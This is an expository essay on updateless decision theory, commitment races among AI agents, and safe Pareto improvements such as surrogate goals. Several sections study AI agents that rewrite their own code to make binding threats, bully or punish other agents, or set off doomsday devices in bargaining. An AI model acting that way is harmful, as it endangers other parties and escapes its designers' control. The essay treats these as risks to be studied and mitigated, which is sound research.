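An updateful agent would refuse every time and lose nothing. An updateless agent could also have avoided most of the loss if its prior had allowed for biased coins, as in the mugging with demonstration flips. It loses because its prior leaves out the truth and it is never allowed to replace that prior.

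### Learning something and acting on it

Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off in letting new information affect their later actions. An agent that does so can respond well to whatever it finds, but it loses the benefit of commitment, because anyone who can predict its response can take advantage of it. Knowing a distant digit of pi might be useful in many ways, but an agent that lets the digit affect its answer to Omega gives up the $450 it could expect from a policy of paying.

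An agent can have both benefits if it knows exactly where the digit will matter. Soto imagines a quiz-show host who asks whether the digit is even. An agent that foresees both the host and Omega can plan to use the digit when answering the host and ignore it when dealing with Omega. Real agents can't list every situation in advance, so they need general rules about which information may affect which actions. They have to choose those rules before they know what the information is good for.

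Soto objects to having the agent learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision is itself an action that either depends on the information or doesn't. Suppose the agent has computed that the digit is even and now asks whether to use this fact when Omega comes. If it consults the digit to answer, it will see that using the fact saves $100, so it will refuse to pay, and Omega will have predicted that. If it doesn't consult the digit, it is following a rule based on its earlier beliefs, so it is updateless about the digit.

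Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents never need to avoid information. Such an agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so learning it can't disrupt the agent's coordination with the selves it might have been. The agent would have a reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it merely for knowing something and left itself worse off by doing so.

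Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated in describing updateless agents as scared of learning. He answered that the issue is which actions may depend on the information. An agent has to decide this by its prior, and no rule for deciding it works well for every prior. Yudkowsky's point therefore doesn't remove the loss of $89 a game. That agent watches every coin and can report that 99% landed heads, but it still pays because, under its prior, past coins are irrelevant to the next one.

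Another commenter hoped to design a decision theory that no information could harm. Soto was fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent meets that standard, and such an agent can't correct a mistake in its prior.

Soto also compared updateless agents to gamblers who maximize their expected wealth. If such a gambler is repeatedly offered even odds on an event with a 60% chance, he bets everything each time and has a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten rounds. Gamblers who bet only a fraction of their money survive longer, and updateful agents might outlast updateless ones for a similar reason. But updateful agents might also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them, and Soto didn't claim to know which effect is larger.

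### How far back should the prior lie?

A poor prior usually matters less as evidence comes in, because Bayesians with different but reasonable priors tend to end up agreeing. Wyeth (2025) objects that updatelessness removes this reassurance. If the agent is also logically updateless, it may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

For example, suppose an agent's early beliefs give every 20-digit number a 50% chance of being prime. In each game, Omega picks one of these numbers at random. If it isn't prime, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, Omega gives the agent $1,000, provided Omega predicted that the agent would pay when asked. The agent expects to gain an average of $450 a game by paying. But only about 2.2% of 20-digit numbers are prime, so it loses an average of about $76 a game, and it keeps paying even after it proves how rare primes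 are.

Taking the prior from a later date avoids this mistake but gives up whatever the agent would have gained by committing earlier. Wyeth talked to many updateless decision theorists over a week and found no agreement on the right date. On the strongest view, the agent should judge policies using a prior from before it existed, since somebody may have studied its code when deciding whether to build it. It would then know only what pure reason can establish. Wyeth doubted that planning from such a position was sensible, and expected agents that care about every mathematically possible world to lose out to agents that care only about this one.

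A more moderate view starts from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about the world. Wyeth asked why the agent shouldn't then make its commitments at that moment. The agent can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have wanted. On this reading, updatelessness partly makes up for limited computing power, but that same limit also makes the agent's early beliefs about mathematics so poor.

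Wyeth thought a carefully constructed prior might help if it made almost every commitment look bad until the agent was well informed, but had none to offer and leaned toward son of EDT instead.

### Revising the prior when a new possibility comes up

Some mistakes come from failing to think of a possibility at all. In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed a rule for such cases. Whenever an agent conceives of something new, it does two things:

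1. It replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, if it had been aware of the new possibility then.
2. It switches to the policy that is best by this revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and a predictor drive toward each other. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight, and nothing if the predictor swerves and she drives straight. Alice has thought of only one kind of predictor, which foresees her response and swerves if she would otherwise drive into it. Her best policy is therefore to drive straight whatever move she sees, and she expects to lose nothing.

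The predictor then drives straight at her. It occurs to Alice that it may be a "crazy" predictor, which drives straight whatever she plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that she now thinks she should have given to this at the start. Her two policies for this situation are worth:

- Drive straight: −10*p*, because a normal predictor would have swerved
- Swerve: −1, because both kinds of predictor drive straight

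Swerving is better if *p* is above 1/10. If Alice thinks she should have considered the two kinds equally likely, driving straight is worth −5, so she swerves. A closed-minded agent, which keeps its original prior, would crash.

Revising a prior in this way differs from updating on the evidence. Suppose Alice settles on a *p* of 5%. Driving straight is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she drives straight. A normal predictor would have swerved against someone with her policy, so she can infer that she is facing a crazy one and is about to crash. She accepts the crash because the same policy would have made a normal predictor swerve.

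Open-mindedness can also be exploited. If Alice would swerve after thinking of crazy predictors, a normal predictor can drive straight at her to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a variant that does not revise its policy when doing so would let someone exploit it this way. With a *p* of one half, that variant keeps driving straight, at an expected loss of 5 under its revised prior. They show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality.

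An open-minded agent might still want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: that staying open-minded takes too much computation, that it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or that others would treat it differently if it were closed-minded. The third could apply if a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more convincing commitment.

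The rule also leaves open where *p* should come from. A popular partial answer is reverse Bayesianism, which *Awareness revision and belief extension* describes as preserving the ratios between one's earlier probabilities. If you gave two explanations 60% and 40%, and then think of a third that deserves 50%, the first two fall to 30% and 20%. This doesn't help Alice, because she had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so any *p* satisfies reverse Bayesianism. Anna Mahtani has also produced counterexamples, and a new hypothesis can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If a late bus and a late train seemed equally likely to explain why your friend is late, and you then realize that the bus drivers might be on strike, the bus becomes the better explanation.

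Stronger principles are hard to justify. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) applied the usual arguments for Bayesian updating to cases of growing awareness and found that they support several different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that open-minded Bayesianism, the theory of learning from which the updateless version takes its name, loses the classical guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis. A modified version keeps a form of this guarantee.

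Open-minded updatelessness helps with Omega's biased coins if the agent had never considered that the coins might be biased. An agent that had considered bias and ruled it out discovers no new possibility, so it keeps paying unless it can also revise its prior when it finds better principles for choosing one. Macé and colleagues wanted to allow such revisions too, but left them for later work.

### Lizards and a mugging that never ends

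LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as letting an agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on evidence. Demski, who wrote that summary, had defended the idea in August 2024 with two thought experiments.

In the first example, Omega comes back every week and always uses the same coin toss. The coin landed heads, so Omega asks for $100 each week, forever. If it had landed tails, Omega would instead have given money each week to agents it predicted would pay on heads. Under the prior, paying is worth as much in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspected that most people would feel foolish by then, especially if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers were happy to keep paying, and he came to think his second example was more persuasive.

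In that example, an agent's prior includes a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone with an updateful policy. Let *L* be the prior probability of living there and *R* the reward. An updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega if

*L* × *R* > (1 − *L*) × $450

If *L* is 50%, any reward above $450 is enough. If *L* is one in a million, the reward has to be about $450 million. But a prior broad enough to learn from will contain many strange worlds with enormous rewards. An updateless agent keeps the lizards in its calculations even after it finds that it lives on Earth, whereas an updateful agent drops them.

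One reader objected that worlds rewarding the opposite behavior might cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski admitted overstating his case but doubted that everything would cancel. He still expected an updateless agent with a broad prior to often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

Demski described a condition, "eventual learning", that prevents this. At time *t* the agent chooses policies using the beliefs it held at an earlier time *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down, and the agent first learns in week 10 how Omega's unchanging coin landed. It pays from week 10 through week 99, for a total of $9,000, and stops in week 100. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always judges its policy by beliefs it held before the toss, so it keeps paying. He offered the condition to show what UDT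 lacks and was not sure that rationality requires it.

One objection is that an agent which eventually updates has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never updates. Demski replied that nobody had yet proved that updateless agents don't rewrite themselves, and that one with a broad, partly nonsensical prior would probably do so out of ignorance. He also argued that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates and built an AI that could tell which was right, they would want the AI to find out and act on the answer, even if that meant changing its prior.

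Soto was not persuaded, arguing that changing a prior in response to something learned is still updating, and that somebody might exploit it like any other update. Demski was willing to assume there are no such opponents in order to prove theorems. He also pointed out that an agent facing many muggings can pay in some and refuse in others, and so get part of the benefit of each. Soto accepted this, but said that it doesn't remove the trade-off within any single decision.

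### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's compromise needs a way to decide how often to pay. Garrabrant and a pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, had both suggested treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain, and Demski tried this on a short series of muggings. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will offer five muggings on one coin. In the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without one. If both worlds would otherwise end up with nothing, the products are:

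| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $1,500 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $2,500 | 750,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $3,500 | 700,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $4,500 | 450,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $5,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. Standard UDT would pay all five times, because the average of the two outcomes rises with each payment, even though the self that sees heads loses everything.

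Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a general proposal and applies it to an AI that must learn what people value. They value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will soon find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, making whichever one people value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so UDT learns what people value.

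However, people might also care about what the AI would have made if their values had been different. If they care about that other world as much as their own, always making rainbows is worth 200 half the time, or 100 on average. Making what people want in each world is still worth 95. An AI using UDT then makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT starts from what an updateful agent would do, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. It then picks the policy with the largest product of gains over those amounts. In this example, neither amount can rise unless the other falls, so both stay the same. Under the original prior, this gives up 5 units on average, but people who value puppies no longer risk getting none. No policy would be better by UDT's standard if the prior probability of the puppy hypothesis were about 53% instead of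 50%. Demski calls the adjusted prior "fair" and the original one "honest".

One commenter thought always making rainbows was right, since people who care equally about both worlds should prefer whatever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds represented what people want. But he meant the odds to represent uncertainty about people's true values, and in that case half of the possible answers lead to disaster.

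Opposed hypotheses are a more serious problem for the method. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no policy is a gain under both, so the product can never rise above zero and the agent has no reason to make improvements that would be gains under all the others. In a very broad set, every hypothesis may have an opposite. Another commenter noticed that a policy that loses 10 units under each of two hypotheses has a product of 100, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The agent can avoid this by considering only policies that are not a loss under any hypothesis.

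### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed the simpler remedy of updating on the results of all computations but on no observations. Such an agent would pay Omega when Omega uses a coin toss, but not when Omega uses a digit the agent has computed. It would also stop paying in the game with 20-digit numbers once it had worked out how rare primes are. But it would still lose $89 a game on the biased coins, because a record of coin tosses is an observation.

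Soto gave two replies. The first was that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter thought the line was easy to draw, since whatever an agent calculates internally is a computation and whatever comes through its senses is an observation. But this makes the agent's choice depend heavily on where the agent ends. It refuses to pay Omega if it works out a digit of pi with its own processor, but pays if it reads the same digit in a printed table. Soto doubted that this mattered much in practice and was willing to assume that all the relevant agents would draw the line in the same place.

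His second reply was that other agents might not follow the rule of updating on computations. If they all did, an agent could safely do the same. But some might start with different priors and commit themselves before working out what the others would do, hoping to gain from those who give way. The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining problem in which ignoring computations helps, because Soto's examples seemed mainly to show that it causes disasters. Soto was short of time and suggested discussing it in person. The commenter would accept losing some value for a theory that never discourages thinking, and thought an agent could sometimes recover the loss by binding itself in advance. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose how to bind itself before it had done much thinking.

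### UDT 1.01

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to make updateless decision theory work with limited computing power. No method can do well in every environment, because an environment might reward an agent only for following a particular policy in all conceivable circumstances, and the agent could not find that policy by trial and error. Diffractor therefore looked for good long-run results under restrictions on the environment. Soto summarized the main restriction as the assumption that not too many facts are harmful to learn.

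Diffractor distinguishes observations that an agent can plan for, such as the side on which a coin lands, from those that turn up while it is planning, such as an estimate of what a policy is worth. An agent can't plan its response to all of the second kind, because making a good plan produces more of them. UDT 1.01 handles this by using the beliefs of different selves to weigh different effects of an action:

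- For effects on the future, it uses the agent's current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, which arise when somebody predicted the action, it uses those of the past self that expected to be affected.
- For effects on possibilities that didn't happen, it uses those of the latest self that didn't yet know what would happen.

It also adds a correction for cases in which a past self expected its later self to judge badly.

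In the ordinary mugging, the latest self that didn't know how the coin would land gave each side a 50% chance, so the agent pays. With the biased coins, that self had already seen the earlier tosses. If it had learned from them that heads comes up 99% of the time, it values the prize at $10 and the payments at $99, so the agent refuses. Refusing avoids the loss of $89 a game, and the agent remains updateless about the current coin. The commitments are also flexible, so an agent that discovers a use for its $100 that is worth $5,000 to it can keep the money.

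Diffractor's main result is that, whatever method an agent already uses in a given situation, mixing in a little UDT 1.01 does at least as well as mixing in a little of anything else. An agent that improves this way does so one small step at a time, so it can still get stuck in a poor pattern, such as pressing the red button twice. The result requires strong assumptions, and Diffractor couldn't simply use a logical inductor for the agent's beliefs. By December 2025, Diffractor had posted five of the ten planned parts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

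One of the assumptions is that the agent can usually expect to choose at least as well later as it would now. This assumption fails against an opponent that can see a commitment the agent makes today but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent would decide tomorrow. The agent may then do better to commit before it has finished thinking.

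## Commitment races

If two agents can each gain by committing before they finish thinking, each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that such races could lead AIs to make binding commitments while they still understand very little, with disastrous results for everyone involved.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar danger in 1984. He imagined people who can't deceive each other and almost never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. They benefit from becoming "threat-fulfillers", who carry out threats even when doing so is worse for them, because everyone else will then give in. The others can protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", since threatening a known threat-ignorer gains nothing. But if a threat-fulfiller with a bomb momentarily forgets that the other person is a threat-ignorer and repeats an old threat,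 both of them die.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

The standard example is Chicken, the game that Alice played against a predictor. Suppose two ordinary drivers play it with these payoffs:

| | The other swerves | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 each | 1 for you, 3 for the other |
| You drive on | 3 for you, 1 for the other | −10 each |

If you are sure that the other driver will drive on, you should swerve, since 1 is better than −10. The same is true for the other driver. So if you throw your steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, the other driver will swerve and you will get 3.

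The other driver can also do this to you. Suppose you expect that if you wait, you will see the other wheel fly out and have to swerve, so waiting is worth 1. If you throw out your own wheel now, there is some probability *p* that the other driver notices in time and swerves. Otherwise you have both committed, and you crash. Throwing out your wheel is therefore worth

3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 10

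which is more than 1 if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%.

If both drivers put *p* at 90%, each expects 1.7 from committing and 1 from waiting, so both throw out their steering wheels and get −10.

The drivers might have avoided this if each had expected the other to wait and then swerve. Waiting would then have been worth 2, and committing would have been better only if *p* were above 12/13, or about 92%. So at 90%, a driver commits only because the other seems about to commit.

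Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies, since a child who hands over lunch money once can expect the bully to come back. But the stakes are sometimes so high that reputation hardly matters.

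### First in the order of learning

An agent wins the race if the other learns of its commitment before making its own. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo points out that the winner can be the agent that commits later in time. Suppose one AI starts running in 2030 and another in 2040. The older AI works out what people are likely to build later and concludes that the newer AI will drive on whatever happens, so it plans to swerve. The newer AI, which has never thought about the older one, drives on and gets 3.

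Thinking about an opponent can therefore hurt an agent. Soto notes that guessing what an opponent will do is a very rough way of simulating it, and that even basic game theory reveals something about its likely strategy. An agent that always makes the best response to what it knows will swerve once it has worked out that its opponent won't. If the opponent can foresee this, the agent would have done better not to work it out. More computing power hurt the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor for the same reason.

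An obvious defence is to refuse to look, since a commitment has no effect on someone who never learns of it. One reader suggested that the drivers wear blindfolds. If both do, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel, and they are back in ordinary Chicken. With these payoffs, if both swerve 11 times out of 12, neither can gain by changing strategy, and they crash in about one game in 144. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on whatever you believed beforehand. A blindfold also doesn't stop the other driver from seeing you.

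### Many commitments at once

Kokotajlo wrote that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An updateless agent's policy covers every threat and demand it might ever face. If its prior implies that most agents will predict its demands and give in, the best policy is to make demands and punish refusal. If the prior implies that other agents have already committed to demands of their own, the best policy may be to give in. An updateless agent can thus bully some agents and give in to others, depending on what it believed when it became updateless.

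In Chicken, an agent whose prior puts *p* at 90% might adopt the policy of driving on no matter what it sees. It then drives on even if it sees that the other driver has no steering wheel. It made the same mistake with Omega's biased coins, but here the other driver suffers too.

One reader argued that updateless agents don't need to hurry, because they can wait for a threat and then do what they would have committed to earlier if they had been as intelligent as they are now. Kokotajlo replied that their current intelligence includes the knowledge that the threat has occurred, and it isn't clear how to remove that knowledge and keep the rest.

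Another reader thought that updateless agents couldn't race, because an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what it was always going to do, so neither agent decides first. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result of its calculation in advance. Until it does, an agent may believe that settling on aggression early would make the other more likely to yield, and that belief is enough to start a race.

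### The arms race in thinking time

AI developers can be caught in the same race. Dai worries that rival developers would give their AIs too little time to think, which could happen even if the race never ended in conflict.

Suppose each of two builders can let its AI think for a day or for a year before it commits. An AI that commits while the other is still thinking gets 3 and leaves the other 1. If both think for the same time, luck decides who goes first, so each gets 2 on average. But an AI that has thought for only a day also makes some foolish commitments, which cost it 0.8. The average results for your AI are:

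| | The other thinks for a year | The other thinks for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yours thinks for a year | 2 | 1 |
| Yours thinks for a day | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Each builder does better by choosing a day, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose a day and get 1.2, although each would have got 2 if both had chosen a year.

People often object that an advanced AI wouldn't make a commitment that even a human can see is foolish. Kokotajlo answers that the AI may commit early, when it understands less than we do. It will weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of going first, but that advantage pushes it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone. In policy selection, the best choice of *f* therefore depends on how soon an agent's opponents will choose their own policies.

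The builders may be able to avoid this outcome if they reason alike. A builder who expects the other to make the same choice compares 2 with 1.2 and chooses a year. People made a similar point in a 2009 online discussion about agents that decide how much computing power to use. The commenter who later found that discussion thought it would be very hard to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think.

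### Two definitions of fairness

Agents can also end up in conflict when neither means to bully the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about commitment races and rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

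The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units of a resource to divide, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice can use all 100 units, but Bob can use at most 50.

- Under the Nash solution, each gets 50 units, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their gains.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Alice gets about 67 units and Bob about 33, because each then has two-thirds of the most they could use.

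If Alice has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob to Nash, they demand about 117 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully. If they had adopted each other's definitions, Alice would ask for 50 and Bob for 33, leaving 17 units.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats and costly fights, though fairly rare among people today, might not be rare among AIs. An AI can bind itself simply by changing its code, other AIs may find its threats easier to believe, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate. People are bad at binding themselves. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her threats would have been much more dangerous if she could have made herself carry them out.

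### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky believes that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another player must agree on how to split $10, and the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. He would then get about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing, but the other player would get slightly less than $5 and so gain nothing by demanding more than that.

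The same policy works in Chicken. If you swerve with a probability slightly below 12/13 when you see that the other driver has thrown out the wheel, the other driver expects slightly less than

12/13 × 3 − 1/13 × 10 = 2

which is what both of you could have had by swerving. Your own expectation falls from 1 to about 0.15, and you crash once in 13 games.

The policy deters only opponents who take it into account before committing. Another participant pointed out that an aggressive agent may already have committed for a similar reason, fearing that it would lose bargaining power if it compromised. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, but it may still suffer when others carry out their threats.

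Soto objected that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's method against him. Suppose the opponent thinks its fair share is $7 and punishes you more the further your idea of its fair share is from $7. You would then gain by adopting its idea of fairness, just as Yudkowsky's policy was meant to make others accept $5.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not play in a way that rewards whoever reasons one level further. If an opponent tried this, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was. Soto answered that refusing still costs you the dollar that the opponent would have left you. He also considered Yudkowsky's rule one more idea of fairness, and saw no reason to expect most superintelligent agents to share it. Yudkowsky's policy shows that an agent need not give way to whoever commits first, but Soto seems right that this doesn't ensure that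 all agents will choose compatible policies.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued instead that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain at a distance by simulating each other have no need to hurry. Each can think for as long as it likes and make its commitment before it simulates the other. The post accepts that the two commitments may then clash, and proposes a rule to limit the damage.

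Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. It destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for each point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Without this extra penalty, an agent could safely claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%, because otherwise it would still be left with 49%. With the penalty, both sides end up with 47%. The damage grows quickly if the same rule applies to larger claims:

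| Each side claims | Each side gets | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

If Alice and Bob used this rule with their different definitions of fairness, they would destroy half of the resource, leaving Alice with about 33 units and Bob with about 17.

The post's author soon lost some confidence in the solution. On 13 April they gave it a 75% chance of working, citing the risk that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately before committing. Three days later they described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent gains by adding an exception under which it yields to any opponent that committed before learning of the exception. This rewards opponents for committing in ignorance, so the race could start again. The author still thought the rule might stop small clashes from growing into disasters.

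A commenter on the post defended refusing such opponents, arguing that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding, even if what remains of the opponent can no longer decide anything. If many agents bound themselves in order to exploit others, everyone would suspect unyielding opponents and refuse them, and the tactic would stop working. The post's author found this plausible, but only if the decision to refuse can influence much simpler agents that can't simulate the agent refusing.

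Soto argues that superintelligent agents won't necessarily solve commitment races just because they are so capable, though many people expect them to. He says greater intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. As an AI improves, beating a human at Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. He thinks coordination is more like playing the copy, since smarter agents get better at cooperating but also at tricking each other out of a larger share. Cooperation might still improve faster than trickery, but that is a further assumption. In 2024 he gave less than a 50% chance that most superintelligent agents would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

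Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone he knew of had got stuck in roughly the same place. He thought agents might try to win the races as cleverly as they could, while also trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like.

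Kokotajlo expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these races well, but he wasn't confident that people would build such agents. Choosing purely by consequences works well when an agent is alone, so an AI might learn to choose this way and be caught in a race before it learned anything better. But if many agents resist exploitation, bullying them wastes resources and may turn them all against the bully. He expected AIs to do better than humans on the whole, but still made the problem one of his main priorities.

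### Commitments that come back

An agent can reduce the pressure to commit by controlling what it thinks about. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could keep thinking about most things but delay working out what hostile agents might do until it knew more about cooperation. Updating only on computations would remove the pressure, but others might not follow that rule. An agent could also commit early to a procedure for making agreements and apply it later, when its beliefs are better, but it would still need to decide which agreements count as fair.

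A protocol called Boomerang tries to give agents that have already committed time to reconsider. A researcher in the MATS training program designed it for agents that register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or the records of an international body. It has three basic rules:

- Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and nobody can shorten it.
- Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
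- A decision may depend on someone else's decision only if the other commitment becomes final earlier.

Suppose the tentative period is one minute. Alice commits to driving on one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash, but here Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I cancel mine." Alice can't make her decision depend on his, because hers becomes final first. Alice drives on and gets 3, and Bob swerves and gets 1.

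Both know who committed first, and Bob's safe choice is to cancel if Alice doesn't, though he could still insist on driving on and hope to frighten her into canceling. Without the sealing, they would race to announce their final decisions.

A fourth rule lets the agents improve on hasty commitments by allowing an earlier decision to depend on a later one if both agents agree. In the designer's example, swerving ruins Bob's paintwork and costs him 20, while Alice gets 10 for driving on. During the tentative period, Bob proposes that they both stop, and offers to declare her the tougher driver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

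The designer thought the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the protocol, because an agent can make an irrevocable commitment outside it. An agent might also insist on driving on to build a reputation for ruthlessness, or hire a trusted go-between to make its decision credible before the period ends. The protocol can't help agents that bind themselves by rewriting their code long before they meet.

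### Bargaining the same way with less to lose

Agents that commit to incompatible demands could still agree to make the resulting conflict less destructive. The idea began with surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea to safe Pareto improvements.

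DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. The formal version requires only that nobody ends up worse off. Let *s* be the list of strategies the agents would have used and T(*s*) the list after the change. Then T is a safe Pareto improvement if

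*u*ᵢ(T(*s*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*)

for every agent *i* and every *s* in the set being considered, where *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. The change is "safe" because the agents don't have to know which strategies they would have used, or agree on what is fair.

A surrogate goal works by redirecting threats at something harmless. Suppose an AI is building a successor to manage its property. It expects someone to demand $100 from the successor and threaten to wreck a machine worth $1,000, which would cost the threatener $10 to do. The successor would give in 80% of the time. The AI therefore also makes the successor care about a worthless file, so that it minds losing the file as much as losing the machine and gives in to threats against either equally often. Deleting the file costs the threatener only $9, so the threatener threatens the file instead:

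| | Threat against the machine | Threat against the file |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's average loss, by its original goals | $280 | $80 |
| The threatener's average gain | $78 | $78.20 |

The successor still pays $100 in 80% of cases, but when it refuses, it loses only a worthless file. If the successor gives in with probability *c*, the AI saves $1,000 × (1 − *c*) on average and the threatener saves $1 × (1 − *c*), so neither is worse off for any value of *c*.

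This works only if the successor treats both threats alike. If it gave in to threats against the file 70% of the time, the threatener would gain only $67.30 from making them and would go back to threatening the machine. If it gave in more often than before, it would be easier to exploit. The agent need not change its goals in general, as long as others believe it will respond the same way to both kinds of threat.

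Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if neither gives way, each will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Agents could also simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

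### When each side would agree to it

Agents may all reject a change that would benefit everyone if everyone adopted it. An agent might fear that others will bargain harder once they know it will adopt the change, whether or not they adopt it themselves. Agents might also insist on different changes, which would give them something new to fight over.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to take part in the same safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. An AI that gave in completely would get 40%, so the improvement guarantees each at least that much. The rule for dividing the pie would leave them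 with 20% each.

According to DiGiovanni, the proof relies on these assumptions:

- The agents choose their commitments independently of each other.
- No agent expects those who stay out to bargain harder against it because it takes part.
- Each agent can check how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments.

The second assumption is plausible if an agent offers a fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against it, since anyone who did would lose the fallback. But it could fail if agents set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Unpublished work suggests the argument may not need the first assumption, though DiGiovanni has yet to check this precisely. He also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which other agents could exploit.

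Making conflict less destructive can also tempt agents to demand more. Suppose the other side will certainly accept a demand for 50% and will accept 60% with probability *q*. If a refusal leads to a war that destroys everything, demanding 60% is better only if *q* is above 5/6. If a safe Pareto improvement guarantees the demander 50% after a refusal, demanding 60% is better whenever *q* is above zero. Other agents may therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if it won't lead to higher demands.

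DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways to state this requirement. "Participation independence" requires an agent to demand as much as it would have if the other side had stayed out. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to demand as much as it would have if it had *known* beforehand that the other side would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, but would have demanded only 50% from someone it knew would stay out. This agent meets the first requirement but fails the second, and its higher demand could start a real war with someone who doesn't take part. Researchers have not settled which requirement other agents would insist on.

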